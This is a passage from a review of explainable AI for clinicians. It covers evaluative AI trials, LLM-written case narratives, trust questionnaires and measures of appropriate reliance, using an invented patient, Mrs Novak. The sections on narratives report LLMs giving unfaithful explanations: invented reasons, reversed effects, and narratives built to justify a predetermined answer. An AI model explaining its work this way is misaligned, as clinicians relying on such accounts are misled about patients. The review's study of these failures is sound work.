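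Their model also treats findings as independent. A fever speeds up the heart, so a program that adds full weight for both the fever and the fast heart rate counts some of the same evidence twice. Le and colleagues do suggest letting users adjust the weights. For example, a dermatologist could set the weight of hair in a photograph to zero because the hair is irrelevant to the diagnosis.

### Experiments on house prices and incomes

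Le and colleagues asked 302 lay people to judge whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. One group saw the model's answer and the evidence for it. A second group saw the same evidence without the answer, which is a form of cognitive forcing. The third, the evaluative group, saw the evidence on all three prices but no answer. The error score is the average squared gap between the probabilities people gave and the truth, so lower is better.

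| | Answer and its evidence | Evidence for hidden answer | Evidence on all prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error score | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Agreed with the model when it was wrong | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Disagreed with the model when it was right | 17.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |
| Minutes taken | 17.9 | 18.6 | 18.1 |

The evaluative group scored significantly better than both other groups and took no longer. But over-reliance fell just as far in the group that saw evidence for only one hidden answer, so the drop in over-reliance seems to come from hiding the answer. This fits Miller's argument about fixation, though a simpler explanation is that people can't copy an answer they haven't seen. Seeing evidence on every price mainly helped people avoid rejecting correct answers.

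The researchers also selected the houses so that the model was wrong about half of them. The evaluative group agreed with wrong answers 20.6 percentage points less often than the group that saw the answer, but rejected right ones 6.6 points more often. If those rates stayed the same with a better model, hiding the answer would lead to fewer correct decisions than showing it once the model was right more than about 76% of the time. That figure favors evaluative AI, because it assumes that everyone who avoided the model's wrong answer chose the right one. People would probably behave differently with a better model, but the experiment does not show that evaluative AI would help doctors who use an accurate one.

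In a second experiment, 95 people did the same task and wrote down their reasons. The group that saw evidence on all three prices drew on it more than the other groups did, and some of its members noticed when two prices had about equally strong support. But they were still misled when the evidence favoured the wrong price. For one house, all the evidence supported a medium price and there was strong evidence against a high one. Everyone in the group chose medium, but the correct answer was high.

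*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) reports a less encouraging result with 375 lay people in Germany. Participants used 20 characteristics, such as age and education, to estimate the chance that each of four people earned more than the median income, with a bonus of up to £6 for accuracy. The evaluative group had to click to see the evidence for and against.

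| Help from AI | Error score | Seconds per estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence, displayed immediately | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evaluative AI | 0.230 | 52 |

The differences in error could be due to chance, so the experiment does not show that evaluative AI made people less accurate. Evaluative AI did make them slower than people who had only a recommendation or no help. Only 57 of the 91 people in the evaluative group opened all the evidence every time. When people in that group described their reasoning afterwards, they mentioned an average of 1.6 characteristics, compared with 3.1 among people working alone. Kornowicz suspects that they left some of the thinking to the AI, which the design was supposed to prevent.

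Miller anticipated the objection that people who ignore recommendations and explanations may ignore evidence too, and replied that evaluative AI gives people more control and follows the way they naturally make decisions. Kornowicz's results count against that reply, but the task was not a very good test of it. The task had only two possible answers, so evidence against one was evidence for the other, and there was no third option that people might have overlooked without the evidence. The model was also only slightly more accurate than people working alone, which left it little room to help.

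### Tests with clinicians

Neither experiment involved clinicians, who know more than lay people about what the evidence means and have more to lose from a mistake. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) presents a version for skin cancer that finds features in an image and shows how they count for and against each diagnosis. *Domain 2*, a web page about a study of skin cancer diagnosis, lists the seven features the study used. They include irregular pigmentation and whitish veils, but also hair, so users would have to disregard some of the evidence themselves.

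Participants in that study diagnose lesions with both a recommendation-driven and a hypothesis-driven program, rate which is better and discuss their decisions in an interview. The page gives no results. The ratings alone would be weak evidence of which program is better, because Buçinca and colleagues found that people may dislike a design that makes them less likely to follow bad advice.

The closest test with clinicians used a somewhat different tool. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) describes a program that lets clinicians in kidney medicine and obstetrics explore the data behind a patient's predicted risk. They took about as long with the program as without it. Their accuracy was 10% higher with it, but a difference of that size could easily be chance (p = 0.62). Clinicians, especially junior ones, found the features that explained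 the risk very useful. The study suggests that exploring evidence need not slow doctors down, but because the program displayed its prediction, the study cannot show what happens when a program withholds its answer.

### Where withholding the answer makes sense

The obvious objection to Prudence is that Bluster's answer may be right. *Experienced dermatologists outperform AI in real-world skin cancer diagnosis* (McNulty, 2026) describes a study of skin lesions in which a modern AI model chose the right diagnosis 72.2% of the time, compared with 74.2% for experts with more than ten years' experience. HealthDay's *Performance of AI, Human Readers Compared for Skin Lesion Diagnosis* (2026) adds that the model outperformed readers with less than three years' experience. Hiding the model's answer might make little difference to an expert, but a beginner would lose advice that is usually better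 than their own judgement. Yet Miller cites research suggesting that novices are also more likely to over-rely on AI, so the people with most to gain from the answer may be the least able to tell when it is wrong.

Doctors may also use a good answer badly. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of what they already knew. Information about the patient's context did improve their performance. These results offer some support for giving doctors evidence, especially facts they don't already have, but could equally support teaching them how to use predictions.

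Evaluative AI also depends on the doctor to think of the right hypothesis. Highlighting likely options helps, as in Miller's skin example. Miller suggests that a program could also let the doctor choose a diagnosis and intervene only if its own prediction strongly conflicts with that choice. This would catch some mistakes while leaving the doctor in charge. But doctors would soon learn to take no warning as agreement, and the program would then be making recommendations after all.

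Miller limits the proposal to medium- or high-stakes decisions that a human is accountable for and that are rare enough to leave time to explore. Recommendations may work better when the stakes are low, time is short or decisions must be made on a large scale. Mrs Novak's alert is a poor fit because delay could kill her and the doctor may get many such alerts in a night. It would make more sense for the program to raise the alarm as it does now, and for the doctor to explore other causes once any urgent treatment has begun.

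None of this protects the doctor from misleading evidence. Koon (2025), in *A Beautiful Mind*, also argues for tools that leave the conclusion to the user, and points out that experts may want to test a tool to find its limits. For example, Mrs Novak's doctor could ask for evidence of a condition they have already ruled out. If the program still produces evidence that looks strong, they should be more sceptical of its evidence for pneumonia.

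A more basic limitation is that a program like the one Le and colleagues built weighs each finding separately. Mrs Novak's vomiting, cough and fever would each get a separate bar on the chart. The chart would not show the order in which they happened, which is much of the reason to think she inhaled something.

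## Explanations written as a clinical narrative

A narrative keeps the order of events, which a chart of separate findings loses. Supporters of narrative explanation want software to present cases this way because clinicians already learn, remember and hand over cases as stories.

### Why clinicians tell cases as stories

Kathryn Montgomery, a literary scholar who studied doctors at work in teaching hospitals, defended this idea in *Doctors' Stories* (1991) and *How Doctors Think* (2006). She argued that medicine uses science but is not a science, because doctors have to work out what is wrong with one person, which general laws don't settle. They interpret the patient's signs by fitting them into a story. The standard case presentation gives that story a fixed order, from the patient's complaint through its history and the examination to the diagnosis. Montgomery also warned that the doctor's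 story can leave out what the illness means to the patient.

Doctors train on clinical narratives. In the early 1900s Richard Cabot, a physician at Massachusetts General Hospital, began holding seminars in which an expert received a former patient's file, asked for more details and worked towards a diagnosis. As Harvard Medical School recounts, the group then compared the diagnosis with the pathologists' conclusion, which was often based on an autopsy. The *New England Journal of Medicine* has published accounts of these seminars for more than a century.

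In 1984 Paul Feltovich and Howard Barrows proposed that doctors store knowledge of a disease as an "illness script", which covers the conditions that make the disease likely, the fault in the body and the consequences. For pneumonia from inhaled vomit, the script would start with an operation and vomiting, continue with stomach contents injuring the lungs, and end with a cough, fever and fast breathing. Henk Schmidt, Geoffrey Norman and Henny Boshuizen argued in 1990 that students reason step by step from biology, while experienced doctors mostly recognise a script. If they are right, an experienced doctor should be able to quickly take in a narrative that follows the script, and to notice when a part is missing.

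The way doctors hand over patients suggests that a story is not enough by itself. In a widely used method called I-PASS, the outgoing doctor summarises the patient's story but also states how ill the patient is, lists what needs doing and says what might go wrong. The incoming doctor then repeats the main points. Amy Starmer and colleagues reported in 2014 that medical errors fell by 23% when nine hospitals introduced I-PASS as part of a training programme.

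### What a narrative adds to a list of findings

Arthur Danto, a philosopher of history, argued in 1965 that a narrative explains a change. It starts with how things were, ends with how they are now, and describes what happened in between to bring the change about. Mrs Novak was recovering normally from her operation and now has a fever, so her narrative has to describe what happened in between to cause it.

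Danto also noticed that historians describe events in light of what came later. Nobody in 1618 could have known that the Thirty Years War had begun. Similarly, a narrator who has settled on pneumonia will begin with the vomiting. One who has settled on a clot will begin with the hours Mrs Novak spent lying still after surgery, and may not mention the vomiting.

A narrative adds claims about how findings are connected, which a list of findings leaves out. In Mrs Novak's case, the added claims are that she inhaled some of the vomit, that this caused the cough, and that the same process explains the fever. A doctor wants to know these things when choosing a treatment, but the claims can be wrong even if every finding is right.

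### How software writes a narrative

The simplest method gives an LLM a table of feature attributions to turn into prose. Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024), in *How good is my story?*, also asked the LLM to suggest why each feature might matter. For Mrs Novak, the result might include this:

> The alert was mainly due to her fast breathing, followed by her temperature of 38.7 °C. Her operation three days ago also raised the risk, because bacteria can enter through a surgical wound.

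The opening sentence lists the findings in the wrong order, since her temperature contributed 21 points and her breathing 18. A program can catch that mistake by comparing the text with the table. The remark about the wound is harder to check, because the table contains no reasons. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues call such additions assumptions. They worry about cases where a table misleadingly suggests that exercise is bad for health and the LLM has to explain why.

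An LLM may also change the attribution. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) notes that LLMs may reverse the direction of an effect that seems counterintuitive. This could hide the results that clinicians most need to see. Doctors questioned the pneumonia model described earlier because it treated asthma as a sign of lower risk. A narrative that said asthma raised the risk would have made the model look sensible.

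Such errors can be rare. In *Explainable AI for Mental Health Emergency Returns* (2025), 99 of 100 narratives matched their source, and the other gave 92 instead of 93. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) shows a worse example, a narrative about a school student that contains a wrong number, reverses the effect of weekend drinking and swaps the order of two factors. He and Martens had an LLM extract the claims from each narrative, used simple rules to compare them with the table, and sent the errors back for correction. With the best of five LLMs, this reduced unfaithful narratives by 90% in three rounds. But the check relies on the table describing the model correctly, and it does not cover invented reasons.

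Another method gives an LLM the patient's notes and a different model's prediction, and asks it to explain the prediction. The LLM has no access to how the other model reached its prediction, so it can only give reasons that would make the prediction plausible. If the prompt said that Mrs Novak was at high risk of sepsis, the LLM might cite her vomiting and cough, which the sepsis program never received. If the prompt said she was at low risk, the LLM could cite her normal blood pressure and oxygen level just as fluently.

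Finally, an LLM can read the case and write both the diagnosis and the account that supports it. There is then no second model for the account to misdescribe, but *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) warns that LLMs may construct a narrative to justify a predetermined answer. The account can also be wrong about the patient. If the nurses had recorded Mrs Novak's cough before her vomiting and the LLM reversed the two, its explanation that she inhaled vomit would depend on that mistake.

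### Whether clinicians prefer prose

Hou and Wang (2025), in *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction*, tested narratives that justify another model's prediction. Their model read admission notes from intensive care and predicted whether the patient would die in hospital. They showed four kinds of explanation to 32 clinicians, of whom 25 were nurses and only three were doctors:

- Free-text rationales, in which GPT-4 gave the top three reasons for and against the predicted outcome.
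- LIME, which highlights words that pushed the prediction one way or the other.
- Highlights of the words to which the model gave most weight internally.
- Three similar past patients who had the predicted outcome.

Fifteen clinicians preferred the rationales and 12 preferred LIME. Eighteen agreed that the rationales increased their confidence, compared with 12 for LIME. Showing similar patients increased trust more than either kind of highlighting, but came last for use in practice.

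Fifteen participants also commented that the rationales were accurate. Hou and Wang used "accurate" for explanations that matched what clinicians expected, so it doesn't mean the rationales described the model correctly. The researchers had checked beforehand that the examples contained no obvious mistakes.

Clinicians could like the model's rationales without learning that its predictions were not very good. It was right about 88% of the time, but roughly 90% of the test patients survived, so predicting survival for everyone would have been right slightly more often. That rule would have missed every death, though, and the model caught some.

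*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision behaviour* (*npj Digital Medicine*, 2025) measured what clinicians did as well as what they liked. Sixty-three surgeons and physicians decided how much blood product to order before an operation, saw an AI system's advice and decided again. The study scored acceptance by how far they moved towards the advice, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (all the way).

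| What clinicians saw | Acceptance | Trust score | Satisfaction score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 0.50 | 25.75 | 18.63 |
| Advice and a SHAP chart | 0.61 | 28.89 | 26.97 |
| Advice, a SHAP chart and a clinical explanation | 0.73 | 30.98 | 31.89 |

At these averages, a surgeon who planned to order two units and was advised to order six would order four with the advice alone and about five with the full explanation. This is a large effect for a short piece of text. But the text was shown in addition to the chart, so we cannot know from this study how well it would work alone. Acceptance also rises whether or not the advice is good.

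In *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare*, Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla (2026) suggest that LLM-written narratives might make SHAP clearer to clinicians. In their study, five people with healthcare backgrounds used a chat assistant and a dashboard of charts to explore the same heart disease model. They found strengths in both, and all three who gave interviews wanted a combination. In *CHiRPE* (2026), clinical experts likewise found charts of symptoms with short narrative summaries the easiest to interpret.

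Some clinicians are happy with charts. Cardiovascular professionals in *Prescribing a dose of transparency* liked SHAP because its bars and colours gave them a quick overview. One of Hou and Wang's participants said that highlights save time, but a written rationale gives more depth when there is time to read it. The preference for prose may also have little to do with its content. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) tested medical students and members of the public, and found that an explanation's format often mattered more than its content.

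### An AI system that writes like an expert

In *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians*, Buckley, Conci and colleagues (2025) describe Dr. CaBot, a system they built to write discussions like those in Cabot's conferences. It finds two similar published cases and gives their expert discussions to an LLM as examples of style. The LLM searches about 1.6 million abstracts up to 25 times and writes a differential diagnosis in continuous prose with citations. CaBot can also narrate a slide presentation, for which the researchers told it to use words like "uh" and "um".

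Five internal medicine physicians read 31 pairs of discussions, one in each pair written by CaBot and the other by the journal's human expert. They identified the source correctly in only 16 of 62 judgements (26%), when guessing would have given about half. The judgements came in pairs, so they were not independent, but a score this low suggests the physicians often took the machine's writing for the expert's. One physician thought a human's text had "AI speech patterns". The physicians also rated the texts in 22 of the pairs, and scored CaBot higher for the overall quality of the diagnosis, the justification of each possibility, the citations and how well the text would engage a learner.

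These results are impressive, but the researchers had asked CaBot to imitate experts. The ratings do not show whether readers can tell its good discussions from its bad ones. In a separate test, CaBot read letters about 72 patients whose previous doctors had been unable to diagnose them. Its first choice matched the eventual diagnosis, or the specialists' leading suggestion, in 35 cases. Some letters already mentioned the answer, and in a group of 26 that did not, its first choice was right six times. Its discussions probably read just as well when the first choice was wrong. Harvard Medical School said the system was not yet ready for clinical use.

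### Narratives that display their sources

CaBot's citations give a doctor something to check besides the narrative. An LLM that uses tools can also show each search or calculation in its reasoning. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (Yan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this increases trust. It used 315 cases with images, mostly from exams, textbooks and similar sources. OpenAI's o3 answered them once with tools and once without, and the older GPT-4o answered them without written reasoning. Three physicians from different US institutions judged the responses without knowing which system had produced them.

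In one case, a 24-year-old woman's heart was beating 194 times a minute. Without tools, o3 recommended adenosine, the usual first treatment. With tools, it again considered adenosine first, then checked that choice against her history of poorly controlled asthma. It found a guideline that warned adenosine could dangerously narrow her airways, and correctly recommended verapamil instead. A doctor reading o3's explanation could open the guideline.

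The physicians preferred the tool-using model's reasoning in 265 of 315 cases (84.1%). They could reject both accounts, so they did not necessarily prefer the version without tools in the other 50. The main reason for preferring the tool-using model's reasoning, in 119 of the 265 cases, was that it cited literature or guidelines. When they rejected its reasoning, the most common problems were circular reasoning (21 cases) and misapplying evidence the model had found (15).

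The physicians also ranked the three final answers by how willing they would be to adopt them. Yan and colleagues counted it as over-reliance when a physician ranked a wrong answer first.

| | o3 with tools | o3 without tools |
|---|---|---|
| Answers ranked first | 48.9% | 32.1% |
| Wrong answers ranked first | 23.9% | 27.4% |
| Right answers not ranked first | 4.6% | 52.9% |

Seeing the tools made physicians much more favourable to the model but barely changed over-reliance, and the difference between 23.9% and 27.4% could easily be chance. Yan and colleagues report a significant improvement only for both kinds of error combined, and about two thirds of that drop comes from physicians passing over fewer right answers (5 instead of 37). The tool-using model was right in just 34.9% of cases, although it could name up to five answers each time. Physicians ranked 154 of its answers first, and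 49 of those were wrong.

Rankings measure reliance poorly. When all three answers are wrong, one still has to come first, even if the physician would have acted on none. When both versions of o3 are right, only one can come first, and the other counts as a right answer the physician distrusted. The study therefore shows which reasoning physicians preferred, but not how often they would have followed bad advice on a ward.

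Yan and colleagues collected the outputs in June 2025. Models have improved greatly since then, so the accuracy figure does not apply to current systems. They chose o3 because it showed the tools it used, and they say newer models no longer did. If that is still true of the models hospitals buy, doctors will get better answers but have less information for checking them.

### Coherence is not evidence

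People can find a story convincing for reasons unrelated to whether it is true. In 1988 Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie gave mock jurors the same evidence from a murder trial in different orders. When the prosecution's evidence followed the order of events and the defence's came witness by witness, 78% of jurors found the defendant guilty. When the researchers swapped the two orders, 31% did.

Adding detail can have a similar effect, even on doctors. In a 1983 study, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman told doctors about a woman who had a clot in her lung after an operation. Most thought she was more likely to have both breathlessness and weakness on one side of her body than to have the weakness at all. That is impossible, because everyone with both has the weakness. Breathlessness is typical of a clot, so it seems to make the whole description fit. Across five such problems, doctors made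 this mistake 91% of the time.

The same arithmetic applies to Mrs Novak. Suppose there is a 60% chance that she has pneumonia and, if she does, a 50% chance that inhaled vomit caused it. The full story then has only a 30% chance of being true, though it is more convincing than the diagnosis alone.

The philosopher David Velleman argued in 2003 that a story can give its audience an emotional sense of completion, which they may mistake for understanding how the events came about. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil reported a similar illusion with everyday objects in 2002. People thought they understood how things like zips and flush toilets work, but rated their understanding lower after trying to explain them.

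Text written by LLMs may encourage this illusion. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) found that adding such text to explanation charts raised readers' sense of understanding by 0.35 points on a five-point scale and their trust by 0.26. Readers seemed to trust more because they felt they understood more. But the study relied on readers' own ratings of their understanding, so those who confidently misunderstood would also have scored high.

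In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) tested whether the content of a narrative matters. They used LLMs in place of human readers and asked them to judge how large the errors were in forecasts of a household's electricity consumption. The LLMs were right 45% of the time without a narrative, 48% with the correct one, and 46% with one written about a different week. These differences could be due to chance. The LLMs' average confidence was 3.81 out of 5 without a narrative, 3.95 with the correct one, and 3.90 with the one about a different week, so the mismatched narrative raised confidence almost as much.

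Lukassen and colleagues then fed the forecasting model distorted data. The LLM judges recognised 30% of the resulting forecasts as unreliable when they saw no narrative, but only 15% when they saw one. Doctors might react differently, but the same could plausibly happen on a ward, because the narratives explained away numbers that should have looked suspicious.

Supporters of narrative can reply that a story makes claims a clinician can check. Mrs Novak's doctor can look up when she vomited and when the cough began, listen to her chest, and see whether an X-ray shows damage where inhaled material usually settles. If the cough began before the vomiting, the story is wrong. *PaperTrail* (2026) cites a study in which LLM explanations increased people's reliance on both right and wrong answers, while sources they could verify reduced reliance on wrong ones.

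This is a good reply if doctors do the checking, but asking them whether an explanation was useful won't show whether they did. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (2024) found that physicians' ratings of an explanation's usefulness did not correlate with how much attention they paid to it. Good prose also makes checking harder, because it can move from what is on record to what the writer has inferred without marking the change. Software could counter this by linking each event to its entry in the patient's notes. In Mrs Novak's narrative, the vomiting, cough and fever would have links, but the claim that she inhaled something would not.

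## How clinicians' trust is measured

Physicians' ratings of an explanation may reveal little about whether they used it, so researchers need other measures of whether it improved physicians' trust. Besides using questionnaires, researchers can record what clinicians do with the system's advice or check whether clinicians are more confident when they are right.

### Asking clinicians

Jiun-Yin Jian, Ann Bisantz and Colin Drury published the best-known trust questionnaire in 2000, for automated systems in general rather than for medicine. People rate 12 statements from 1 to 7, such as "I am wary of the system" and "The system is reliable". A scale by Maria Madsen and Shirley Gregor, from the same year, separates beliefs about a system's competence from faith in it and personal attachment to it. Robert Hoffman and colleagues later made a shorter scale for explainable AI, based partly on older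 ones.

One of Hoffman's items asks whether people can count on the tool to be correct all the time. No medical AI is always correct, so a clinician who agrees has misjudged the tool but gets a higher trust score. Trust scales generally have this problem because they measure how much people trust a system, regardless of how much trust it deserves. In 2019, Robert Gutzwiller and colleagues reported another problem, that the order of Jian's statements can bias scores towards trust.

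Most researchers in healthcare do not use an established scale anyway. Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, examined 82 user studies and recorded what each one measured:

| Measure | Studies |
|---|---|
| Understanding of the system or explanation | 33 |
| Trust | about 30 |
| Performance on the task | 23 |
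| Confidence in one's own decision | 22 |
| Reliance | 2 |

The figure for reliance is low partly because the reviewers define reliance narrowly, as willingness to hand control to the machine. They list separately another ten studies that tracked whether clinicians changed their decisions or agreed with the AI. Even so, researchers asked about trust roughly three times as often as they recorded whether advice changed clinicians' decisions.

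Most of the 82 studies used questions their authors had written, and almost none reused questions from an earlier study, so two studies that report a rise in trust may not have measured the same thing. Samples were also small. Of the 41 purely quantitative studies, 21 had 16 or fewer participants, and only six of those 21 acknowledged this as a limitation.

Even a better questionnaire would not show what clinicians do. Rosenbacke (2025), in *Cognitive Challenges in Human-AI Collaboration*, interviewed 11 Swedish physicians as they made diagnoses with help from an AI system. One said, "It is a must to have the explanation available", but changed four diagnoses on the AI's advice alone and none after seeing the explanations. Another said that explanations improve trust, then ignored the advice both with and without them.

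### Recording what clinicians do with advice

The simplest measure of behaviour is agreement, or how often the clinician's final answer matches the AI's. It includes cases in which the clinician would have given the same answer alone. Researchers therefore often ask for a first answer, show the advice and ask again. If the answer is a diagnosis, they count how often people switch. If it is a number, they can calculate the weight of advice:

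weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a sonographer estimates from an ultrasound image that a pregnancy is at 24 weeks, a program estimates 28, and the sonographer settles on 27. The sonographer has moved three of the four weeks toward the program's estimate, so the weight of advice is 0.75. A weight of 0 means the sonographer ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it. A negative weight means they moved away from the advice, and a weight above 1 means they moved past it. The acceptance scores in the study of blood orders before surgery worked in much the same way.

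The weight of advice measures influence, whether good or bad. It would be 0.75 in this example even if the pregnancy were really at 20 weeks. It also can't be calculated when the clinician and the program agree from the start, because the formula would then divide by zero.

Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (2025), measured trust, reliance and performance separately in one experiment. Nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar estimated the stage of pregnancy from 65 images of foetal heads, first alone, then with an AI estimate, and then with the estimate and an explanation, with at least a day between rounds. The explanation matched parts of the image to similar parts of the AI's training images.

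| | Alone | With AI estimate | With estimate and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in days | 23.5 | 15.7 | 14.3 |
| Estimates within the AI's range | 35% | 70% | 73% |
| Weight of advice | – | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| "I trust the algorithm" (1 to 5) | – | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| Confidence in own estimate (1 to 5) | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |

The AI's estimates clearly helped. When the researchers added explanations, the only statistically significant change was the small rise in confidence, which may have come from participants seeing the same images a third time. With ten participants, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. It still shows that the choice of measure matters, because a researcher who asked only about confidence would have reported a benefit from explanations that did not appear in the answers about trust.

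Individual participants also reacted in opposite ways, which the averages do not show. One participant's agreement with the AI rose from 49% to 98% when explanations were shown. Another's fell from 97% to 69%, and this person's average error grew by 4.4 days. This participant wrote that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought".

Nicolson and colleagues also measured whether reliance was appropriate. This is difficult to judge when almost every estimate is slightly wrong, so they compared the AI's error with the participant's. Reliance was appropriate if the participant moved towards the AI's estimate when it was closer to the truth than the participant's first estimate, and did not when it was further away. Reliance was appropriate for 65.8% of images without explanations and 69.2% with them, again not a significant difference.

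This definition avoids an arbitrary cut-off for a "correct" estimate, but it can misclassify good decisions. Suppose the true gestational age is 30 weeks, the sonographer says 28 and the AI says 33. Because the AI is further off, any move towards its estimate counts as over-reliance, even if the sonographer settles on exactly 30. Nicolson and colleagues acknowledge that their definition doesn't account for whether the final estimate improved.

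### Accepting good corrections and resisting bad ones

Appropriate reliance is easier to measure when an answer is simply right or wrong. In 2023 Max Schemmer and colleagues proposed measuring it with two separate rates, which can be called the correction rate and the resistance rate:

correction rate = initially wrong answers corrected after right advice / all initially wrong answers that received right advice

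resistance rate = initially right answers kept despite wrong advice / all initially right answers that received wrong advice

An invented example shows why both are necessary. A clinician judges 100 cases, first alone and then with advice from an AI system.

| Who was right at first | Cases | Right after advice alone | Right after advice with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 60 | 60 | 60 |
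| Only the AI | 20 | 10 | 16 |
| Only the clinician | 10 | 9 | 4 |
| Neither | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 79 | 80 |

The clinician and the AI disagree in 30 cases. The clinician follows the AI in 11 of them without explanations and in 22 with explanations. Accuracy rises by one case in 100, although the developer could truthfully advertise that explanations double the uptake of advice. The correction rate rises from 50% to 80%, but the resistance rate falls from 90% to 40%.

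This means that six more patients get the right diagnosis and five more get a wrong one that the clinician had originally avoided. Whether this is an improvement depends on how serious the mistakes are. If the six had sepsis and the five received unnecessary antibiotics, most doctors would accept the trade-off.

The effect of explanations also depends on how accurate the AI is. Suppose it is less accurate for another hospital's patients, so that only the AI is right in 15 cases and only the clinician is right in another 15. If both rates stay the same, the clinician would be right in 81 cases without explanations and 78 with them. A hospital can do this calculation with its own figures if it knows the two rates, but not if it knows only the overall accuracy from another study.

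### When the clinician and the AI are both wrong

Neither rate includes the ten cases in which both were wrong. Rosenbacke, who also led the review of trust studies described earlier, puts these cases in a separate category. The categories build on work by Ekaterina Jussupow and colleagues.

| Error | Clinician's first answer | AI's advice | What the clinician does |
|---|---|---|---|
| True conflict | Wrong | Right | Keeps the wrong answer |
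| False conflict | Right | Wrong | Switches to the wrong answer |
| False confirmation | Wrong | Wrong | Keeps the wrong answer |

The AI's advice is "true" if it is correct and "false" if it is wrong. It is a "conflict" if it contradicts the clinician and a "confirmation" if it agrees. In the invented example, explanations reduce errors in true conflicts from ten to four but increase errors in false conflicts from one to six. The ten errors in false confirmations remain and now make up half of all errors.

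Suppose Mrs Novak has a clot in her lung, but her doctor suspects pneumonia and an AI system also predicts pneumonia. A researcher who counted how often doctors changed their diagnosis after seeing the system's answer would find no change here. A researcher who studied only disagreements would exclude the case, and one who counted agreement would record it as a success. The doctor would probably also report high trust, as the clinicians in Chanda and colleagues' skin cancer study did when the system agreed with them.

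In Rosenbacke's study, 11 physicians judged whether each of ten children was at risk of repeated ear infections, first alone, then with AI advice, and then with SHAP explanations as well. This produced 330 diagnoses, but from only 110 physician-child pairs. Rosenbacke deliberately made the AI's advice wrong for four of the children.

| Correct diagnoses | Alone | With AI advice | With advice and explanation |
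|---|---|---|---|
| All children | 50% | 53% | 57% |
| When the AI was right | 53% | 67% | 79% |
| When the AI was wrong | 45% | 32% | 25% |

Overall accuracy rose modestly because the AI was right more often than it was wrong. The physicians rarely reconsidered a diagnosis when the AI agreed with them. One explained, "I don't change where I'm already correct," although the AI's agreement did not show that the diagnosis was correct.

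By the end, the physicians had made 33 errors in cases where the AI was wrong, and Rosenbacke classes 29 of them as false confirmations. In six of those 29, the physicians had been right until the AI's advice changed their minds in the second round, so these six belong with the false conflict errors. The remaining 23 false confirmations are still the largest category, about half of all 47 errors, though an AI that was wrong less than 40% of the time would have produced fewer.

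Rosenbacke and two co-authors then reanalysed Chanda and colleagues' data, which covered 4,512 melanoma diagnoses by 109 clinicians across the three phases of the experiment. The AI was wrong in 19.6% of cases, and the clinicians, working alone, were wrong in 33.8%. They multiplied the two rates to estimate a false confirmation rate of 6.6%.

This calculation assumes that the AI's mistakes and the clinicians' mistakes are independent. Wies, Hauser and Brinker (2024), in *Reply to: False conflict and false confirmation errors*, counted the cases instead. Of 1,508 diagnoses made with explanations, the AI and the clinician's first answer were both wrong in 150 (9.9%), and the clinician stayed wrong in 131 of those. The 150 cases are about 50% more than the multiplication would predict, presumably because some moles are hard for everyone to diagnose. An AI system's agreement should therefore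 reassure a doctor less than the system's accuracy suggests.

The counts also give the two rates of appropriate reliance. Clinicians corrected 199 of their 359 wrong answers when the AI was right (55%) and kept 82 of their 146 right answers when it was wrong (56%). When they disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer more often if it was right than if it was wrong (55% versus 44%), so they could tell good advice from bad, but not very well.

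Rosenbacke concludes that false conflict errors cancelled most of the benefit of corrections. But in these counts they cancelled about a third of it, with 64 right answers lost and 199 gained.

Wies and colleagues add a fourth category, the true confirmation error, in which the clinician and the AI are both right but the clinician then switches to a wrong answer. This happened 58 times. They suggest that unrealistic explanations may be to blame. A simpler possibility is that people are inconsistent, since at least two weeks passed between phases and a clinician may see the same mole differently on another day. If so, some of the 64 switches after wrong advice would have happened anyway. To find out how many, researchers would need a comparison group that judged the images twice without any advice. (The fuller set of categories is already in use: *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision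 support tool* applies it to oncologists' decisions about lung cancer.)

Chance also complicates the claim that AI harms the best clinicians. The 15 clinicians who did best alone gave 26 wrong answers without AI and 38 with its advice and explanations. The researchers had picked them for their scores on about 14 images each, and some of those scores must have been lucky, so the group would probably have done worse the second time even without AI.

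Hendrik Kempt and Saskia Nagel have suggested that a doctor who uses AI for a second opinion needs to consult another human only if the AI substantially disagrees. Rosenbacke and three co-authors object in *AI and XAI second opinion* (2025) that this rule would let every false confirmation through. They estimate from simulations that such errors make up 5% to 30% of joint decisions, depending mainly on how accurate the doctor and the AI are.

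The AI's responsibility for these errors is less clear, since the clinician was wrong before seeing its advice. The AI does harm if its agreement makes the clinician stop investigating. The physicians in the ear infection study could not order another test or ask a colleague, so the study could not measure this directly. The closest available evidence is on confidence.

### Whether confidence tracks correctness

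A clinician's confidence, like a program's risk score, is well calibrated if it matches how often the clinician is right. Researchers can check whether advice improves this match or only makes clinicians more confident.

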